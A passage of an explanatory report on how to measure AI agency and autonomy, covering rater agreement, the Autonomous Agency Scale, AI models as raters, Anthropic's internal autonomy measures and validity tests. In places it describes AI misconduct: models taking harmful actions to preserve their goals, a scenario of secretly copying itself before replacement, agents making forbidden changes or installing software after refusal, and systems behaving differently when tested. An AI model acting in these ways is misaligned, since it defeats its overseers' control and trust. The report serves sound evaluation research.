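They agree on 35 of the 50 systems, or 0.70. But they would sometimes agree even if they guessed. Rater A says "agent" 60% of the time and rater B 50% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "agent" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the systems and both would say "not an agent" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

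kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what we would expect from chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. Suppose both raters say "agent" for 44 of the 50 systems and disagree on the other six, each saying "agent" for three of them. They agree on 88% of the systems, but kappa is −0.06 because raters who each say "agent" 94% of the time would agree on about 89% by chance. Evaluators cannot tell from this sample whether the raters can recognise a non-agent, so they should include systems that clearly fail.

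Ordinary kappa also gives every disagreement the same weight, which is a problem for a rubric with ordered levels. Suppose two raters place 40 systems on the draft scale, each using every level ten times, and agree on 24. Kappa is 0.47 whether their ratings of the other 16 all differ by one level or all differ by three. A weighted kappa that counts a three-level difference as three times as bad as a one-level difference is 0.68 if they all differ by one level and 0.04 if they all differ by three.

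For three or more raters who sort systems into categories, Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa. Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered levels and missing ratings. He accepts an alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, and proposes at least 0.70 for scoring safety and risk and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or legal compliance. In the example of 50 systems, alpha is also about 0.40, so those ratings fall below all three thresholds.

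### Can training settle disagreements?

Trainers usually give raters practice cases, compare their reasons and clarify the wording. The raters then score new cases without seeing each other's answers.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, followed a similar procedure to judge the conduct of customer-service agents. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change an airline's or a shop's records. They saw the company's policy, the transcript and the changes to the records, but not the model's identity, the automated evaluators' verdicts or what the benchmark counted as correct.

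The raters answered three questions about each conversation. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.686 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.477 on whether it had made the right decision about changing the records. They agreed in only 65% of cases on whether it had complied with the policy. They met once to clarify this criterion, decided to judge only the final result and not mistakes corrected along the way, and labelled the conversations again.

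Agreement on compliance rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.306. Both raters now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63%. They then discussed the 80 labels they still disagreed on and recorded a reason for each decision. This produced one agreed set of labels, but it does not show that another pair of raters would reach the same answers. Evaluators should therefore report the agreement measured before such a discussion.

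Raters also agree more on some questions than on others. Caban and three language models independently classified 55 papers on agent evaluation. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.834 when they identified which agreement statistic, if any, a paper reported, because the answer is printed in the paper. It was only 0.536 when they judged whether the statistic suited the study. Caban judged that 80% of the papers used unsuitable statistics, reported them incompletely or omitted them, but the four raters' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

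His most secure finding is that 26 of the 55 papers reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different failures, and five of them did not rate anything themselves, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

Raters will probably agree more often on whether a coding agent needs approval to delete a file than on whether it has goals of its own. Evaluators can improve agreement by replacing the question about goals with several questions about behaviour, but the answers might not measure whether the agent has goals.

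### What rating errors do to each form of definition

Suppose a definition requires three conditions, and a rater judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the rater judges all three correctly 0.9³ = 73% of the time. A system that meets all three conditions therefore has a 27% chance of wrongly failing.

With the same error rate, a definition that requires every condition excludes true agents more often than it admits near misses. A system that meets only two of the three conditions passes by mistake if the rater gets those two right and the third wrong, which happens about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

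If any two of the three properties are enough, a system with all three is scored as qualifying 97% of the time, because one mistake doesn't change the result. A system with exactly two is scored as qualifying only 83% of the time, because missing either one usually disqualifies it. A counting rule therefore makes scoring mistakes less likely to change the result for systems well above the threshold than for those just meeting it.

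Averaging scores partly cancels out independent errors. If each score has a typical error of 0.1, the mean of three scores has a typical error of 0.1/√3, or about 0.06, and the mean of five about 0.04. Even a small error can change the verdict on a system whose mean is close to the cut-off.

A rater's errors are often correlated, however. A rater who believes a company's advertisements may overrate its product on every property, and averaging cannot remove a bias that all the scores share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the typical error in the mean of three scores is about 0.08. For a list of required conditions, correlated errors make it more likely that every judgement is correct. If the rater always gets all three judgements right or all three wrong, all three are right 90% of the time, compared with 73% when the errors are independent.

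Caban also multiplies to describe how reliability falls over the stages of an agent evaluation. His formula sets an upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation:

*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃.

*V*₁ measures how well the test tasks represent the intended ones, *V*₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real users, and *V*₃ how well the graders agree with an independent standard. If the three values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42.

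Caban calls this a heuristic, not a proven theorem. This caution is justified because the three values are different kinds of quantity, and it is unclear what their product is a share of. He could not complete the calculation for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined because none had a usable value for *V*₃. Most scored agents by a fixed rule, so they had no second rater to compare.

The evidence for problems at individual stages is stronger. In one study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. In another, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

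### The Autonomous Agency Scale

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, July 2026) provides a complete rubric for agency. It is meant to measure how far an AI system directs its own behaviour, not how capable it is. The scale has six levels and seven dimensions, and each dimension has its own tests for levels 1 to 5. The table shows the tests for goal formation.

| Level | General meaning | Test for goal formation |
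|---|---|---|
| 0, dormant | Does nothing without direct input | No separate test |
| 1, responsive | Reacts only to explicit triggers | Carries out only the immediate task in the prompt |
| 2, conditioned | Follows fixed rules or schedules | Uses templates to divide an assigned goal into steps |
| 3, contextual | Adapts to its circumstances within limits | Changes its subgoals to reach an assigned objective |
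| 4, self-directed | Starts actions from its internal state | Creates and pursues its own long-term objectives |
| 5, sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals and ways of operating | Defines its own purpose and overrides tasks that conflict with it |

The other dimensions are cognitive autonomy (thinking without a prompt), temporal persistence (keeping memory and identity between sessions), environmental agency (noticing surroundings and using tools), social agency (starting contact and enforcing boundaries), creative agency (making and publishing work unasked) and self-awareness (modelling the system's own abilities and state).

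The rater scores each dimension twice, once for periods when a user has given the system a task and once for idle periods. Presgraves added this distinction after an earlier version of the scale gave a single score to agents that act freely during a task but do nothing between tasks.

A system must pass a trigger-removal test to reach level 4 in an idle period. The rater considers what the system would do without user prompts, scheduled triggers or events in its environment. If it would do nothing, it can score no higher than 3. Work that a schedule starts earns a 2, and an adaptive response to an event earns a 3. The nightly script would get a 2 because a schedule starts it, even though it needs no supervisor and so is at the top of the draft scale for supervision.

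Presgraves scored the companion Airi, the task agents Hermes, Manus and Claude Code, and the assistants Siri and ChatGPT. In each cell, the active score comes before the idle score.

| Dimension | Airi | Hermes | Manus | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Temporal persistence | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
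| Environmental agency | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Social agency | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative agency | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Self-awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Goal formation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| **Mean** | 3.71 / 3.86 | 2.43 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.71 | 2.29 / 0.57 | 1.71 / 0.29 | 1.57 / 0.86 |

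The three task agents score much lower when idle, and Presgraves attributes all their idle activity to schedules. Only Airi passes the trigger-removal test. Presgraves advises readers to rely on the separate scores, because averaging them treats all dimensions as equally important and all steps between levels as the same size.

Presgraves was the only rater, and he built Airi. He watched Airi for about eleven months but scored the other five systems mainly from documents and product behaviour available in May 2026. He discloses all this, calls those five scores provisional and invites others to repeat the ratings. He also admits that he developed the scale alongside the systems it was first meant to score, so Airi may do well partly because the dimensions match its design.

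Some of his procedure is worth copying. For every score, he quotes the test the system met, records the evidence and explains why he did not award the next level, so another rater can see which judgement to dispute. When a company's claims conflict with documented behaviour, he bases the score on the behaviour.

The result of the trigger-removal test depends on what counts as a trigger. A timer wakes Airi, so removing every trigger might stop it if the timer counts as one. Presgraves does not count a clock as a trigger if it only supplies computing time and the system's internal state determines what happens next in a way nobody could predict from the timer's rule alone. He says a rater who rejects this distinction would cap the affected idle scores at 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's idle scores of 4, its mean would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes's mean.

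The distinction may also include very simple programs. Suppose a script runs every hour and posts a random sentence from its stored notes. The notes and the random-number generator are part of its internal state, and no one could predict the next sentence from the timer. The script arguably passes, though hardly anyone would call it self-directed.

Raters could disagree on several other tests. The level 4 test for environmental agency requires a system to act "without task prompts", yet all three task agents get a 4 for what they do during tasks that users gave them. Level 3, choosing tools to suit a given task, seems to fit them better. Level 4 for social agency combines enforcing boundaries with starting conversations, so raters need a rule for systems that do only one of these. A system at level 1 for self-awareness has no internal model of itself, which is hard to distinguish from level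 0. Nobody has measured how often independent raters agree on the scale.

### AI models as raters

Language models can rate far more cases than people can, and they often give the same verdict when they rate a case again. Im tested whether such consistent verdicts are also accurate, using 2,160 tau2-bench conversations. These came from running 90 tasks three times with each of two agent models under each of four sets of safeguards. GPT-4.1-mini read each transcript twice and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but its overall verdict matched the benchmark's score in only 56.2% of conversations.

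The benchmark checks the agent's actions and the final state of the records against a correct answer, whereas the model judged the conversation. In most disagreements, the model was more lenient than the benchmark. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. The model matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 58% of cases, compared with 82% for the benchmark, which shows that a rater can be highly consistent and still often be wrong.

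The human raters found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the records. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, even after Im added the company's policy to its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, passed 6 of them without the policy. Adding the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good conduct from bad. It then failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human raters had judged correct in every respect.

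A simple rule that used no language model also caught all 11. It compares whether a task calls for a change to the records with whether the agent made one. But someone has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the rule cannot check whether the change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the records. Similarly, a program could find missing approvals in an agent's logs, but it could not determine whether the approver had read the request.

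An AI rater may also misjudge a log if it receives only part of it. Missing information caused a similar error in Im's safeguards, some of which used a model to check each change before the agent made it. In one case, the model rejected a valid request because it could not confirm an order's status, which was missing from the shortened record it received.

Asking AI raters to quote their evidence helps only if someone checks the quotations. Caban required his three models to quote the sentence behind each classification and used a program to search for those sentences in the papers. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper.

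Anthropic has used its own models to rate how much of its AI research they carry out. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, presents these ratings as one of three measurements for the public, along with the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

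Claude, Anthropic's language model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. This prevents the investigator from grading its own report, but both models are versions of Claude and may share biases. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

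The figure is sensitive to the boundary between "close direction" and "supervision", because about two-thirds of the work is at AL3, just below it. If exactly 90% of the work were at AL3 or above and the model wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%. The same error rate would not easily explain the rise since February. Fewer than 1% of tasks were rated AL4 then, so at that error rate less than a tenth of the work could have been at AL3.

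The draft rubric for independence counts only supervision by a person, so it could place an agent at level 3 even though software checks everything it does. For example, Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, while a separate system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. A revised rubric should record automated supervision separately.

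METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). AP (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding does not test the 26% figure, because research can speed up whether Claude leads a task or only helps with it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other evaluators cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

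Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor measures such as the index. The evaluators could rate a random sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish one weighted kappa for their agreement with each other and another for their agreement with Claude.

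## How can one test whether a rubric measures agency or autonomy?

Two raters can agree closely on autonomy scores that partly reflect ability, for example if both give higher scores to agents that solve harder problems. Evaluators therefore need to establish construct validity as well as agreement between raters. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

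### Validity as an argument

A rubric for agency cannot be checked against a trusted measure of agency, because nobody has one. Psychologists have the same difficulty with attributes such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers state what their theory implies about the attribute, such as which other measures it should relate to, and then test those predictions. If a prediction fails, the measure, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, so a single result rarely settles whether a measure is valid.

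Samuel Messick (1995) treated the different kinds of evidence as parts of one argument about what a score means and how people use it. He held that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores. A rubric's scores might support the claim that one product needs less supervision than another, but not the claim that it is more dangerous. Messick also described two general ways a measure can fail, which are leaving out part of the construct and producing scores that depend on something outside it.

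The table gives a test of each kind for a rubric that scores agency from goal pursuit, planning, adaptation and independence.

| Kind of evidence | What evaluators would do | Result that would count against the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Ask experts with different theories of agency what the rubric omits | Several experts name the same missing property |
| Convergent | Change what an agent's actions achieve, as in Kenton and colleagues' causal test, and see whether it adjusts | High scorers adjust no more than low scorers |
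| Discriminant | Compare agency scores with scores on science questions | Agency scores follow science scores as closely as they follow other measures of agency |
| Predictive | Score agents before release, then record how often they abandon long jobs | The scores predict nothing, or nothing that ability does not already predict |
| Known groups | Score versions of one agent that differ in a single property by design | The versions get the same score |
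| Sameness of meaning | Compare robots, coding agents and browser agents with equal scores | Equal scores go with different behaviour in each type |

A rubric can pass some of these tests for the wrong reason. An adult human would outscore a light switch on almost any agency rubric, but the same is true of a vocabulary test, so the result is weak evidence that the rubric measures agency. Comparing known groups is more informative when they differ in the property being measured and in little else. For example, an evaluator could run one coding agent with approval required for every step, then only for risky steps, then for none. Its independence score should rise each time, while its planning score should stay the same.

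### Separating autonomy from capability

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, which combines convergent and discriminant evidence by measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods. Two measures of the same attribute should correlate more strongly than measures of different attributes, even when the different attributes share a method.

Suppose raters use a rubric to score many AI systems for autonomy and capability. Other researchers measure autonomy from deployment logs and capability from a set of test tasks. The numbers in this table are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which here mean the share of variation in a score that is not random error.

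| | Autonomy, rubric | Autonomy, logs | Capability, rubric | Capability, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, rubric | (0.60) | | | |
| Autonomy, logs | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Capability, rubric | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.90) | |
| Capability, tests | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.80 | (0.85) |

The rubric's autonomy score correlates at 0.45 with autonomy in the logs and at 0.70 with rated capability. Random error weakens correlations, so part of this difference could arise because the logs are less reliable than the capability ratings. To correct for this, researchers divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

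0.45 / √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.65, and 0.70 / √(0.60 × 0.90) = 0.95.

After correction, rated autonomy shares about 42% of its variance with autonomy in the logs and about 90% with rated capability. The rubric therefore hardly separates autonomy from capability, although it lists them under separate headings.

The two attributes may really go together because companies give their best systems the most freedom, but this would not explain a correlation of 0.95, since autonomy in the logs has a corrected correlation of only 0.47 with rated capability. The same raters scored both attributes, and they may have given impressive products high marks on everything. Such a shared bias would make 0.95 too high, because the correction assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. But rated autonomy also has a corrected correlation of 0.87 with the test tasks, which the raters did not score.

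Evaluators would need a fairly large sample to reach this conclusion with real data. With only 30 systems, the number in the 2025 AI Agent Index, a difference between correlations of 0.45 and 0.70 could plausibly arise by chance.

If an autonomy rubric measures capability instead, the most likely cause is that its levels describe what a system "can" do, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of autonomy do. To test this, evaluators could keep an agent's permissions fixed and replace its language model with a stronger one. If the agent's autonomy score rose while people approved and monitored its actions as much as before, the rubric would be measuring capability.

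### Capability benchmarks and time horizons

This problem may be common. Lassiter and Bent, who surveyed the field, write that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. But they give no count, and their example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, is a classification, not a benchmark. Their claim is therefore better evidence of how they see the field than of how many evaluations have the problem. They cite Feng and colleagues' argument that evaluations should measure how much involvement an agent requires from its user.

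METR's 50% time horizon is a well-known capability measure that people often read as a measure of autonomy. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR denies that it is the length of time for which agents can act autonomously. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate.

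The estimate is also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A time horizon is relevant to agency because a system that completes a five-hour task has to keep to an assigned goal through many steps. But it doesn't show who chose the goal or who had to approve the steps. A company could require approval for every action of an agent with a long horizon. The thermostat works unsupervised all winter but could not complete any of METR's tasks.

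### Autonomy in deployment logs

Logs from real use come closer to measuring supervision directly, but different indicators in them can conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

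An evaluator who measured only approvals would conclude that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience, but one who measured only interruptions would conclude that they grant less. Anthropic explains that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong. A rubric should therefore record approvals and interruptions separately, as different forms of supervision.

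Turn length is another candidate. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended only on capability, it would have jumped with each release. This is useful discriminant evidence, but users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also smooth out the jumps.

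Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model can finish the same work sooner. It also warns against comparing its figures directly with METR's. Anthropic measured how long an agent ran, and its 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to how long a person would need for the task.

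Evaluators can also create a false relation between autonomy and the kind of work an agent does by how they count human interventions. Lassiter and Bent list two measures: the share of tasks in which a person steps in, and the number of interventions per step. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of stepping in at each step, whatever the task. They will step in at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. On the first measure, an agent that does hundred-step tasks looks much less autonomous than one that does ten-step tasks, although people supervise both in the same way.

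Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, scoring each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A group of routine system checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, so an action can rate high for autonomy and low for risk. But Anthropic could not see whether a person later reviewed the results in the customer's own software. A high autonomy rating may therefore mean only that Anthropic could not see the supervision.

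Checking the draft rubric for independence against logs would also be circular, because raters use logs to apply it. One solution is to let the raters see only settings and technical documents, while a separate team analyses the logs. Another is to add a method that does not depend on observing the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a taxonomy to score the code that runs an agent, without setting the agent any tasks. If code inspection, log analysis and the rubric produced similar rankings of the same agents, this would be much better convergent evidence than agreement between two raters who had read the same advertisement.

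### Does a score mean the same thing for every type of system?

Evaluators can compare robots, chat products and coding agents on one scale only if the same score means the same thing for each. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. In ten minutes of unsupervised work, for example, a coding agent may take hundreds of actions, while a robot vacuum cleaner may clean only one room.

Evaluators can test whether a rubric item depends on the type of system by comparing item results across types for systems with the same total score. Suppose that, among systems with the same total for independence, 80% of coding agents but 30% of customer-service agents work for more than ten minutes without human intervention. The item would then depend partly on the type of product, perhaps because customers expect quick answers. Evaluators could replace it with the number of actions between interventions,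 or compare systems only within a type. With enough systems, they could also check whether each item has the same factor loading in every type.

### Agency as something other than intelligence

Boddy and Joseph argue in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that most agent benchmarks, including τ-bench and METR's time-horizon research, mix up agency and intelligence because they count completed tasks. Boddy and Joseph propose three dimensions of agency that should be independent of intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it can proceed without repeatedly asking for clarification, and goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles.

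Boddy and Joseph want to measure dimensions of agency, such as persistence, inside the model. Researchers would record the model's internal activity during scenarios that call for persistence, for example, and train a simple classifier called a linear probe to recognise the associated pattern. They could then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs, using controls that Boddy and Joseph call "agency sliders". Chen and colleagues had earlier used the same technique to read and change a chat model's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and income group.

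Boddy and Joseph propose that agency is independent of intelligence, but they report no experiment and state that their approach requires validation across domains and types of agent. A good test would be to turn the persistence slider down and give the agent a series of obstacles. If the slider isolates persistence, the agent should give up sooner while its scores on reasoning questions stay about the same.

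Independent operation and goal persistence may be hard to separate cleanly from intelligence because their definitions include abilities that require it. Independent operation includes making reasonable assumptions when information is missing, and goal persistence includes finding a new strategy when the old one fails. An evaluator could reduce the overlap by using tasks that every system in the sample can do and by counting an agent's attempts, whether or not they succeed. Even then, a more intelligent agent might stop earlier because it recognizes that the task is impossible.

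### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's answers about what it would do are unlikely to represent the behaviour of an agent built on the same model. For example, an evaluator could ask the model whether it would keep trying, or whether it would install software after its user refused permission. This would be easier than testing the agent's behaviour, but evaluators need evidence that the model's answers match its behaviour once developers connect it to tools, and that this behaviour carries over from one situation to others. Psychologists who measure extraversion with a questionnaire similarly have to show that people with high scores behave in an extraverted way.

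Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare the two settings in one example. In a questionnaire, a model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it would do so. An agent at work in that company would receive chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and an email about the new version. It would have to notice the email, work out what it means for its own future and think of copying itself. The questionnaire already includes the results of these steps, so the model only has to choose between two answers.

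They concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical and still open. For autonomy, though, part of the answer is already clear, because a chat model and a coding agent built on the same language model could give identical answers to a questionnaire even though they have different tools and permissions.

Questionnaires can also measure an unintended ability. *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares six models' scores on a benchmark of concern for animals with their scores on ARC-AGI-2. The scores were correlated, although skill at logic puzzles should not make a model care more about animals. The post suggests that both tests reward a model for working out what the question's writer wants. It rightly calls this weak evidence, since with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically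 significant by the usual test. But an agency questionnaire could have the same flaw, and evaluators could look for it by comparing models' scores on the questionnaire with their scores on a seemingly unrelated test.

### What observers attribute to a system

A rubric can also measure how much a system looks like an agent. Trafton and colleagues designed the *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* in 2024 to do this. According to the definition in the scale's HRI Scale Database entry, people perceive agency in something when they can take its actions to come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings and less from its surroundings. Observers respond to 13 items, including whether the thing has goals, whether it can show emotions, and how well it would do if asked to host a dinner party.

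The database gives the scale full marks on a checklist of good practice. One criterion is whether the developers reported a test of validity, so full marks show that they reported one but not how well the scale did. Even an excellent result would support only claims about how people perceive a system. A cheerful chat model might score higher than a silent coding agent because it communicates well and seems to have feelings.

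The scale could still help evaluators check an agency rubric. They could have one agent write in a friendly style and then a terse one, keeping its tools and permissions the same. Its perceived agency would probably change, but its rubric score should not. If the rubric score also changed, the raters would be responding to the agent's manner.

### How valid is the existing evidence on agency?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the validity of 19 studies. By loss of control they mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They looked for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to it, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Some studies bear on more than one property, so the team graded 25 pairs of study and property.

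Three authors rated each pair for construct validity, content validity (how much of the property the study covers) and external validity (how far its findings apply outside the experiment). They did not rate agreement with an accepted standard because none exists for these properties.

| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
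| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Three of the studies concern agency, and each received a different grade for construct validity. METR's original paper on time horizons received a "caution", and a later METR post received an "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues prefer the original paper because it covers several domains, which is puzzling, since the later post's title is about how time horizons vary across domains.

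The third study, by Lynch and colleagues, was rated "reasonable". It placed 16 models in simulated crises where they could preserve their goals only by taking a harmful action. Uuk and colleagues use the same experiment as evidence of agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. This is a problem for discriminant validity, because a model that takes the harmful action counts towards all three properties. The three raters each gave the experiment a different grade for construct validity on deception.

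The grades are not very reliable. The raters agreed unanimously on 60% of the 75 scores, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues point out that 78.7% of ratings were "caution", which lowers kappa, and that a statistic less affected by this imbalance gives 0.67. The raters also saw some of the same AI-generated criticisms of the studies, which may have made their judgements more similar.

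Uuk and colleagues judge it "weakly plausible" that current or near-future systems have agency in the sense relevant to loss of control. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The verdict would range from "speculative" with stricter raters to "highly plausible" with more generous ones. The studies cover models available up to mid-2025, so newer systems could well give a different result, but doubts about what the experiments measure would remain even with better models.

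### What should a valid score predict?

A regulator may care less about what "agency" means than about which risks a high score predicts. One such risk might be unsanctioned action, such as a coding agent installing software after the programmer has refused permission. To test whether scores predict it, evaluators could score a set of agents, then have a separate team that hasn't seen the scores give each agent a few hundred tasks in which the permitted route fails and a forbidden one would work. The team would count how often each agent takes the forbidden route.

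Different properties should predict different results. Goal persistence might predict how often an agent looks for a way around an obstacle. Independence from supervision should predict how long a person takes to notice a forbidden action, and perhaps how much damage the agent does in the meantime. The nightly script is at the top of the draft scale for independence but never tries anything it was not written to do, so a low correlation between independence and the number of attempts to get around obstacles would not count against the rubric.

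The rubric's score should also predict something that a measure of capability does not. Suppose capability correlates at 0.60 with the number of forbidden actions, and the rubric's score correlates at 0.70 with capability. If the score is related to forbidden actions only through capability, its expected correlation with them is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. If an evaluator found that correlation, the rubric would have added nothing to a capability test, though the evaluator might still report that agency predicts misconduct.

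Even a valid agency score may predict behavior poorly, because a persistent and capable agent can also be strongly inclined to respect a refusal. Agents may behave differently when tested, too. As a rule of thumb, *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* suggests asking whether a system would score better if it knew it was being tested. That knowledge does not help with solving a physics problem, but it can help a system appear honest or obedient. Evaluators should therefore make the tasks resemble ordinary work and, where they can, check the predictions against incidents in real use.

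### What would count against each form of definition?

Validity tests can also provide evidence about the definition behind a rubric, if that definition makes a prediction. A rule that only counts properties doesn't predict how they correlate, so finding no correlations wouldn't count against it. But it would count against the rule if systems that qualified through different combinations of properties had nothing else in common. For example, suppose the score is meant to warn of unsanctioned actions, but only systems with one combination take them. The rule would then group together systems that a regulator needs to distinguish.

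Boyd's form of the cluster view is easier to refute because it predicts that causal mechanisms keep the properties together. It would lose support if the correlations disappeared when researchers compared only products sold for the same purpose, or if engineers could change each property without affecting the others.

A counterexample can refute a proposed necessary condition, but evaluators have to check that the property is absent. Suppose 100 agents all have some property, and a rater overlooks it 10% of the time. The rater will report about ten counterexamples, all of them mistakes. If a second rater makes independent errors at the same rate, both will overlook the property in only about one agent.

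A weak correlation between a property and the total agency score would not refute the claim that the property is necessary for agency. If someone has stipulated what "agent" will mean in a contract or a statute, an unpopular verdict about which systems count as agents would not refute the condition either. Critics can show only that the stipulated definition serves its purpose badly.

One experiment could produce evidence against either view. Evaluators would remove one property from a working agent, strengthen the others as far as they can, and measure an outcome that both sides accept as a sign of agency, such as recovering from setbacks without help. Suppose an agent recovers from 70% of setbacks, but from only 10% once evaluators disable its planning. If better memory and more tools raise the rate to 60%, the other properties can largely replace planning, which counts against treating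 it as a necessary condition. If the rate stays near 10% whatever the evaluators add, and the same happens with agents of very different designs, it is hard to argue that planning is dispensable.

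## Which form of definition suits which use?

Any definition of agency will misclassify some systems, so the best choice depends partly on how much harm the mistakes could do. A legislator who misses an agent may leave people without legal protection, and a safety team that misses one may fail to prevent serious damage. A researcher who makes the same mistake can usually correct it later.

### A cut-off based on costs

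Suppose an evaluator believes that a system is an agent with probability *p*, and that missing an agent costs four times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, calling the system a non-agent has an expected cost of 4*p*, and calling it an agent has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The evaluator should call it an agent when

1 − *p* < 4*p*, which means *p* > 0.2.

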